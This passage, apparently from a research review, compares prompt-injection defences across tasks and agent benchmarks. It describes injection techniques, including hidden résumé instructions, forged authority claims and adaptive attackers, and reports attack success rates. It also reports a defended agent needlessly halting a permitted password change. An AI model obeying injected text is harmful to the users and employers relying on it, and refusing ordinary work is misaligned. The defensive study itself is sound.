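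A detector may also need a new threshold for a new task, even if its score still ranks attacked texts above clean ones. Attention Tracker, which also uses the model's attention, flagged no clean reading-comprehension texts on any of Qin and colleagues' six models. In PIArena, it stopped nearly every attack but refused so many clean texts that the model's score fell from 1.00 to 0.61 on SQuAD and by more than half on every other dataset. The two studies used different models and documents, but the thresholds may also have mattered, because Geng and colleagues used the detector's default settings, while Qin and colleagues appear to have chosen thresholds to suit their data.

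### How models learn resistance from text

Training the model could carry over to other tasks better than a detector, because it changes how the model handles instructions in general. Three related methods start from ordinary pairs of an instruction and a text, without tools or agents.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta-SecAlign works. (This is a different team from the one that trained models on harmless conflicting instructions.) For each pair of an instruction and a text, the method takes an instruction from another pair and inserts it at the beginning or end of the text. The undefended model then writes a good answer, which responds to the user's instruction and the clean text, and a bad answer, which responds to the inserted instruction. The text also has its own message role, "input", so that the model can learn not to obey anything in that role.

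Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Let *x* be the clean input, *x*′ the injected one, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the undefended model. The method minimizes

−log σ(β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*′) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*′)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*′) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*′)]).

Here σ is the logistic function and β controls how close the model stays to π₀. The loss falls as the ratio of the good answer's probability to the bad answer's rises above its value in the undefended model.

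Chen and colleagues see a problem with using π₀(· | *x*′) as the reference, because the undefended model often obeys the injection. Staying close to that reference preserves the model's skills but also its weakness. SecPO replaces *x*′ with *x* in the two denominators, so the reference becomes the undefended model reading the clean text. For any one example, this pushes the model in the same direction as DPO, but it gives more weight to examples where the injection most changed the undefended model's preference.

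SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacking model tries up to 240 versions of the injection against the model being trained, and the method keeps the most effective one. Chen and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then reused the resulting injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, with some of the same researchers, address a different weakness. A model often answers the user and also obeys the injection, and a single preference for one whole answer over another does not indicate which part was wrong. In SecOPD, the model writes an answer *z* to the injected input, and the frozen copy scores each token *z*ₜ as if it had read the clean input:

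*A*ₜ = log π₀(*z*ₜ | *x*, *z*₍<ₜ₎) − log π(*z*ₜ | *x*′, *z*₍<ₜ₎),

where *z*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before *z*ₜ. Tokens with a positive *A*ₜ become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If a model explains biodiversity and then adds an unrelated sentence about winter because the text asked for it, the explanation should score well and the sentence badly.

### From text to agents under a standard attack

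Peng and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that gives each answer a single score. They used SEP for the text tests and AgentDojo for the agent tests. The table shows attack success rates, except for the last column, which shows the share of AgentDojo user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Training | Text, fixed attacks | Text, adaptive attack | Agents, fixed attack | Agent utility |
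|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

Results can be compared only within a column, because a text case counts as broken if any of six fixed attacks or ten adaptive attempts succeeds, while each agent case is tested with only one attack.

All three kinds of training on text made agents more secure against the fixed attack, so some of that security carries over. But better results on text did not reliably mean better results on agents. Fixed attacks on text succeeded about a twentieth as often against SecOPD as against Meta-SecAlign, yet the two had almost the same attack success rate on agents. Those agent rates, 4.7% and 5.5%, are about 45 and 52 successful attacks in 949 cases, a difference that could easily be chance. GRPO did best on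 agents, but it was much weaker than SecOPD on text and made the agent worse at its job.

The fixed attacks were also a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker could do. PISmith, the adaptive attack in the table, trains a separate language model to write injections against each defended model. It succeeded against Meta-SecAlign nearly as often as against the undefended model. A simpler adaptive attack, fitted only to the way the model formats its messages, succeeded in 5.5% of cases, so how secure a defence appears against adaptive attacks depends on the strength of the attack used to test it.

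Attacks can also carry over between tasks, so an attacker does not necessarily have to train on the task the developer is trying to protect. In the SecPO experiments, Chen and colleagues trained the PISmith attack on 100 question-answering examples, then tested it without further training on SEP's 30 kinds of host task. It still succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 94.0% of cases.

### From text to agents under stronger attacks

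Peng and colleagues tested SecOPD on agents only with the fixed attack, so its adaptive security there is unknown. Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on agents, again with versions of Qwen3.6-27B:

| Test | No training | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (SEP), fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Text (SEP), three adaptive attacks | 98.1–100% | 90.1–94.0% | 1.8–13.3% |
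| Agents (AgentDojo), fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Agents (AgentDojo), adaptive attack | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Agents (AgentDyn), fixed attacks | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Agents (DTaP-Bench), fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

SecPO's resistance to adaptive attacks largely carried over from text tasks to agent tasks. With up to 800 attempts at each AgentDojo case, the attacker succeeded in 7 of 80 cases against SecPO, compared with 63 against Meta-SecAlign and 65 against the undefended model. With so few cases, the attack's true success rate against SecPO could plausibly be from about 4% to 17%, but the gap between SecPO and Meta-SecAlign is far too large to be chance.

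On the AgentDojo tests, the prompt also repeated the user's request after each tool result, a simple defence that comes with the benchmark. The undefended model's prompt did the same, so the comparison is fair, but the low rates are not due to training alone.

Meta-SecAlign does much worse on DTaP-Bench than on AgentDojo. DTaP-Bench covers 12 kinds of agent work and uses injections that are fixed but stronger. Meta-SecAlign reduced their success by only 5 points. Its security against fixed injections therefore carries over to agents only when the attack is of a familiar kind.

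*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign. A fixed attack succeeded 0.95% of the time on AgentDojo. On InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, an attacker trained against the model succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also picked out 481 DTaP-Bench cases in which the injection was close in meaning to the user's task. In one, the user asks for a diagnosis and the injected text asks for a plausible but wrong one. These injections succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO, compared with 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign and 58.8% against the undefended model. The overall rates imply that about 6% of the remaining injections succeeded against SecPO, so close injections were about twice as likely to succeed against it.

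This is consistent with the results on NTBench, where Meta-SecAlign-70B was far weaker against incorrect near targets than against unrelated ones. But DTaP-Bench and NTBench differ in how well the injection fits the document. The injection in DTaP-Bench's diagnosis example is an open request for a wrong answer, which is easier to recognize as malicious than NTBench's request to leave out one hormone. Good results on the DTaP-Bench cases therefore don't guarantee good results on NTBench.

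The two studies also report different results for Meta-SecAlign, even though they share researchers, a base model and much of the training data. Fixed attacks on SEP succeeded against it 28.9% of the time in one study and 2.9% in the other, while the rates for the undefended model were nearly equal. Chen and colleagues turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning and judged success by a different rule, and either choice might explain part of the gap. A difference of a few points between defences from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

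Both training methods also assume that the application correctly labels untrusted text. If a user pastes an email into a request, as people often do for translation, the email may not reach the model under the "input" role, and the defence could then fail even on a task it otherwise handles well.

### What defences cost on agents

PIArena tests the same defences on agents, mostly with GPT-4o. The table shows three of the benchmarks, with utility first and attack success second. WASP tests web agents, but Geng and colleagues gave the model only one page from each of 84 cases and did not let it act on a live site.

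| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 / 0.42 | 0.56 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.37 |
| PISanitizer | 0.63 / 0.07 | 0.43 / 0.07 | 0.61 / 0.38 |
| DataFilter | 0.68 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.27 |
| PromptArmor | 0.38 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.62 / 0.37 |
| SecAlign++ | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.56 / 0.06 |

On the AgentDojo benchmark, DataFilter and PISanitizer stopped most attacks, and the agent completed more user tasks than it did without a defence, probably because fewer attacks distracted it. On AgentDyn, they stopped attacks just as well, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did without a defence, and with DataFilter it completed less than half as many.

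This is probably because the tasks require different things. In AgentDyn's 60 user tasks, the text the agent reads is supposed to affect what it does next, and some of it contains instructions the agent must follow to finish the user's job. A filter that removes every instruction would remove those too. In AutoDojo, agents were most vulnerable on jobs where the user delegated a lot to the text, and such a filter also does the most damage on those jobs.

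The largest apparent loss of utility is for SecAlign++ on AgentDojo, where utility fell from 0.52 to 0.19, but the two scores probably come from different models. SecAlign++ trains a model's weights, so Geng and colleagues could not have applied it to GPT-4o. They may have used the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, because Wang and colleagues measured a matching utility of 19.1% for that model on AgentDojo under attack. The Llama model it was trained from scored 23.1%. If so, most of the fall comes from replacing GPT-4o with a much weaker model.

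Comparisons that keep the base model the same give a better idea of how much the defence reduces task completion. The table shows the percentage of user tasks each model completed when there was no attack, before and after Meta-SecAlign training. The Llama figures come from Wang and colleagues and the Qwen figures from Chen and colleagues. The others come from Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*.

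| Base model | AgentDojo, before | AgentDojo, after | AgentDyn, before | AgentDyn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 23.7 | – | – |
| Gemma-4-12B | 84.5 | 77.3 | 61.7 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 48.5 | 50.2 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7 | 87.6 | 71.7 | 76.7 |

Training usually lowers the score only a little, and in two of the seven comparisons the trained model did slightly better. The exception is Gemma on AgentDyn, where the score fell 16 points, or about 10 of the 60 tasks. Three separate training runs gave nearly the same result.

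In one failure Dhouib and colleagues examined, the user asks the agent to change a password and finish the job without further help. The site sends a verification code, which the agent can retrieve with its tools. The original model finds the code and changes the password. The defended model stops and asks the user for the code. They found similar failures in Nemotron. They suggest that the training repeatedly punishes the model for following directions in tool results but gives it little reason to follow legitimate ones. The model can then learn the shortcut of using tool results as information but never acting on what they recommend.

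Other results support this explanation. The same training raised Gemma's score on WorkBench, a test of ordinary office tasks, from 55.9 to 66.0, and made little difference on four other tests of tool use. The training therefore does not seem to have made the model worse at using tools in general. The loss appeared on the benchmark where the agent sometimes needs to follow instructions from a third party.

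RAISED tries to remove the shortcut by changing the training examples. The model invents its own agent tasks, many of which it can complete only by following legitimate guidance in a tool result, and adds injections to some of them. It is then trained to choose the same next tokens with the injection as the original model did without it. On AgentDyn, this reduced the attack success rate on Gemma from 53.4% to 1.6%, while utility fell slightly, from 61.7% to 60.0%. The attacks were fixed, so RAISED may be no more secure than Meta-SecAlign against an adaptive attack.

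Simple changes to the prompt may carry over less well than training. BASIS's strongest prompt, which repeated the task after the text and added an explicit warning, usually reduced attack success by 30 to 70 points across four text tasks. Dhouib and colleagues found that repeating the user's task to Gemma agents reduced attack success only from 39.5% to 34.1% on AgentDojo and slightly increased it on AgentDyn. The repetition also lowered Gemma's score on one test of tool use from 57 to 33 when there was no attack. This is only a rough comparison, because the models differed and BASIS's prompt also included a warning.

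### Defences for a single task, and from agents to text

Jatmo, an older approach from 2024, avoids the problem of transfer by using a separate model for each task. Dhouib and colleagues describe these models as never having been trained to follow instructions. An injected command should therefore have less effect on them. However, the developer has to build a new model whenever the task changes, and can do so only for tasks that can be defined in advance, which excludes an agent told to "deal with this email". The approach also would not necessarily stop a model from repeating a false statement in the text.

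Much less is known about whether a defence built for agents works on text tasks. System-level defences mostly don't help there, since a limit on tool calls can't stop a model from putting a false total in a summary. Training might carry over, but Wang and colleagues and Dhouib and colleagues both trained on agent tasks and tested resistance to injections only on agents. Their tests on general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following show only that the models kept most of their other skills.

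A defence may fail on a new task because developers run the model differently there. Wang and colleagues trained an agent to reason about its own earlier mistakes before choosing an action. On Qwen3-8B, this cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.0% to 1.05%, but the rate rose to 14.3% when they turned off the trained model's reasoning. A developer who used that model for a high-volume job such as sorting comments might turn off reasoning to save money, and could lose most of the protection even if the defence worked on that task with reasoning on.

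## What deployed systems and developers' own tests show

Some job applicants hide instructions to AI systems in their résumés. Akdemir and Levy (2025), in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, print 13 examples from the job site Indeed, where they both work. Most tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions and call the applicant an excellent match. In every case they identified, the applicant used tiny white text that a human recruiter would not notice.

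Attacks like these, prompts from real applications, and developers' own security tests are closer to practice than most benchmarks. But they tend to vary several things at once, so they provide less evidence about the effect of the task.

### Labelling résumés

The host task at Indeed is labelling résumés. For each criterion an employer sets, the model gives the résumé a label from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing in it suggests the applicant qualifies. Indeed had produced such labels with simpler methods, and Akdemir and Levy were studying whether a language model could produce them. The test of the planted instructions' effect was therefore an offline experiment, though the instructions themselves were real.

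For that test they used ten injections of their own, including a plain order to ignore instructions, a forged system message, a threat to shut the model down and several appeals to pity. They tried each one on five OpenAI models with 24 combinations of prompt and output format, for a total of 1,200 experiments. In each experiment the model labelled 485 criteria with and without the injection. They counted an injection as successful if it reduced the share of zeros by a statistically significant amount.

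| Model | Success over all set-ups | Best prompt | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 10% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% | 0% | 40% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 0% | 60% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 20% | 90% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 0% | 100% |

These percentages are shares of experiments, not of résumés, so they are not comparable with the attack success rates in other studies. The bar for success was also high. If the correction for multiple comparisons covered all 1,200 experiments, an injection had to cut the share of zeros by roughly 11 points, from about 34%, to count as a success. An injection that raised one label in twenty above zero would have counted as a failure, though it might still have helped some applicants.

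The prompt mattered about as much as the model. All ten injections worked on gpt-4.1-mini with its worst prompt and none with its best. The best prompt overall put the résumé in the user's message, inside tags marking it as untrusted, with a warning before and after it that the applicant was trying to manipulate the evaluation. Only two injections worked against this prompt, both on gpt-4.1-nano. The warning made o4-mini refuse some résumés that contained no injection. Akdemir and Levy did not see this on the other models, but they leave the effect on the overall quality of the labels to future work.

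In half the experiments, the model had to fill in an extra output field stating whether the résumé contained an attempt at manipulation. This also reduced successful injections, from 182 to 135 out of 600. The reduction came entirely from set-ups with the résumé in a user or tool message. When the résumé was in the system message, injections succeeded slightly more often with the extra field than without it.

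The kind of injection also made a large difference. A false claim that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate succeeded in 47% of experiments, compared with 17% for the plain order to ignore instructions and 8% for a plea on behalf of a children's charity. Similarly, for labels in the security-log experiment, forged authority often worked and a direct order never did.

The real snippets mostly resemble the plain order, so they may be less effective than the averages suggest. Akdemir and Levy also inserted each injection three times under its own heading, and found that this worked better than a single copy. Several of the real snippets are requests for a sentence of praise, which a system that returns only numbers cannot write. The applicants had to guess what task the model would be given, and some seem to have expected a chatbot.

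### Attempts that nobody notices

Reviewing a scientific manuscript is a similar task, because the model again judges a text written by someone with a stake in the verdict. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints by researchers at 14 institutions contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. Some authors had used white or tiny text, as the job applicants did. The preprints show that authors tried to influence AI reviewers, but not that any reviewer gave one of those manuscripts to a model or that a score changed as a result. A test of the effect would have to cover both the score and the written comments, because the same injection in the security logs affected labels and prose differently.

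Neither discovery shows how common such attempts are. Akdemir and Levy do not report how many résumés they searched or how many contained an instruction. A search also finds mainly the wordings that the searchers expect. A hidden line claiming two more years of experience would be close to a near-target injection, and it would look like any other line in a résumé. Some applicants may not know that their résumé contains an instruction because, as Akdemir and Levy point out, a third-party tool could have added it.

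The host task also affects which successful attacks become known. When Google Translate answered a question instead of translating it, the user could see the failure at once. If a model labels a résumé 3 instead of 1, the label looks like an ordinary judgement, and the employer would have to check it against the résumé to find the error. Publicly known incidents therefore probably under-represent successful attacks on scoring and labelling tasks.

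### Prompts from real applications

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that researchers have tested too narrow a set of host tasks, mostly classification and simple text generation with short prompts written by the researchers. To check whether this matters, they combined the seven tasks from the 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues with 30 prompts from real applications in OpenAI's GPT store, ranging from a maths tutor to a companion chatbot. They did not attack the live applications or include tools.

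They combined all 37 host tasks with 185 injected tasks and 21 ways of introducing them. Some of the injected tasks were harmless, and others broke the model providers' usage policies. The simple introductions included a false notice that the original task was complete, while the complex ones were mostly jailbreaks. The table shows the average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o-mini.

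| Injected task and introduction | Seven laboratory tasks | 30 application prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, simple | 36.8% | 62.3% |
| Harmless, complex | 18.0% | 42.7% |
| Harmful, simple | 9.6% | 17.4% |
| Harmful, complex | 4.7% | 11.2% |

The newer GPT-5-mini had an even larger relative gap, with average rates of 6.6% on the laboratory tasks and 28.3% on the application prompts.

The breadth of the application seems to matter more than whether it is real. The most vulnerable application was a virtual girlfriend, with an average rate of 63% in the detailed results for the older models. Next came two applications that control only the format or length of the answer, at 58% and 53%. None of the three has a fixed subject. A real application that converts web requests into a standard format had a low rate, similar to the 6% for spam detection. Liu and colleagues found hardly any difference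 between their seven tasks, but all seven are narrow.

However, some of what Cui and colleagues count as obedience may be correct behaviour. In their printed examples, the injected text comes straight after the user's request, and nothing shows that someone else wrote it. One injected request asked the virtual girlfriend to analyse sales of electric cars. Its instructions don't forbid that topic, and a user could reasonably have asked about it. A spam filter that analysed car sales would clearly have failed. The open-ended applications were easier to attack partly because more requests are legitimate there, which is also the problem with delegating tasks to agents.

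The harmful injected tasks provide a fairer comparison, since no application should carry them out. They still succeeded about twice as often with the application prompts as with the laboratory tasks. The answer format could explain some of this difference, because five of the seven laboratory tasks ask only for a label.

Cui and colleagues also measured how much of Llama 3's attention went to the original instruction. Without an attack, the share was 0.69 for the application prompts and 0.63 for the other group. Under attack, the shares were almost identical, for example 0.361 and 0.360 for harmless tasks with complex introductions. They conclude that the injection diverts more attention in real applications, and that this explains why those applications are vulnerable. But if the instruction receives the same share of attention in both groups under attack, attention alone cannot explain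 why the model obeys the injection so much more often in the application prompts. The result fits better with the idea that the task has its effect later, when the model determines how to respond.

Defences also protected the application prompts less well than the laboratory tasks. On Llama 3 with no defence, the average attack success rate was 14.9% for the laboratory tasks and 33.4% for the applications. SecAlign, an earlier version of the training behind Meta-SecAlign, reduced these rates to 0.4% and 10.2%. Putting a special character between the words of untrusted text reduced them to 4.2% and 23.6%. StruQ, another training method, was an exception, with rates of 1.2% and 0.3%. Testing SecAlign only on the seven older laboratory tasks would therefore have greatly underestimated how often attacks succeeded against the applications.

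### Anthropic's results by surface

Developers divide their own tests by *surface*, the kind of environment an agent works in. In coding, the agent edits and runs software; in computer use, it operates a desktop through the screen and mouse; and in browser use, it works on web pages. A surface is broader than a host task, and the same task can be done on different surfaces. For example, an agent could file an expense claim in a browser or through a dedicated tool.

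The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which VentureBeat described in February 2026 as the one AI developer publishing such numbers. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 below come from VentureBeat and from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results. Those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September. (Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest model, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was already reviewing its successor's card in November.)

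| Model | Surface | Attack | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser use | 148 scenarios | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | Fixed, 15 attempts | 0.3% | – |
| Fable 5.1 | Other tool use | Fixed, 15 attempts | 0.0% | – |
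| Fable 5.1 | Computer use | Fixed, 15 attempts | 4.1% | – |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 31 of 40 scenarios | 18 of 40 scenarios |

The Opus 4.6 results suggest that the kind of task matters a great deal, since attacks never succeeded in coding but succeeded in most computer-use cases. One possible reason is that a screenshot mixes the user's own windows with a stranger's text, so the model has few cues about who wrote what. Computer use also did worst against the fixed attacks on Fable 5.1, which the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions, but those attacks succeeded in only 5 of 7,124 runs, too few to support a firm ranking.

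The Fable 5.1 runs also involved an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers when a classifier for dangerous cyber or biological content blocks a request. This happened in about half of the coding runs but in under 10% of the others. Anthropic found that attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against the two models, 0.06% and 0.07%, although the 0.06% represents a single successful attack.

### Attackers, counting rules and safeguards

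Fable 5.1's coding results depended heavily on the attacker. With 15 fixed attempts, the attack success rate was 0.3%. Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, broke 31 of 40 scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios, but the gap between their results, both on coding, is as large as the gap between surfaces on Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers the second test deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers rarely know the target system and risk detection each time they try.

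Anthropic's models rank differently on the two tests. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against the fixed attacks, with overall attack success rates of 1.0% and 4.8% respectively after 15 attempts. It did worse against the adaptive attacker in coding, where 9.3% of attempts succeeded against it without safeguards, compared with 2.7% against Opus 5. The smaller Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in the coding test, at 0.3%.

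The 9.3% of attempts that succeeded broke 78% of the scenarios, so counting scenarios instead of attempts can change a result by a factor of eight. This may explain the gap between two browser results. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and the rate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 80.4%. The first figure is a share of individual attacks, while the second appears to be a share of scenarios, so the newer model was not necessarily more vulnerable.

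The coding scenarios also differed greatly in how often attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same 9.3% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40, but nine were never broken. INFUSE found a similar spread between command-line jobs, so a single rate for "coding" probably hides large differences between coding tasks.

Results for a single model can change when the test does. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark when the model was released. The September card gives 4.8%, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The change for Fable 5 in coding is larger. Digital Applied (2026) quotes 0.41% from Anthropic's June card for adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario, and the September card gives 9.70%. A better-trained attacker or a different set of scenarios could explain the increase, and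 neither would mean that coding had become riskier.

Safeguards also work better in some uses than in others. Without them, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded roughly 80% of the time in both browser use and computer use. With them, the rate was 7% in browser use and 57% in computer use. Most of the difference between the finished products may therefore come from the software around the model rather than from the activity itself. By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting no successful browser attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and it applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

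The benchmark experiments support the warning about fixed attacks, since low success rates on long documents in PIArena rose to nearly 100% once the attacker could adapt. But they differ from the developers' tests on which models are safest. In Anthropic's September results, the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% against 4.8% for Opus 5. In NTBench, incorrect near targets succeeded half as often against Gemini 3.7 Flash as against Opus 5. Gray Swan's attacks aim at irreversible harm such as leaked data, destroyed files and unwanted payments, whereas NTBench's incorrect targets include a missing symptom in a summary. A good score on coding or browsing is therefore weak evidence that the same model will summarize a document faithfully.
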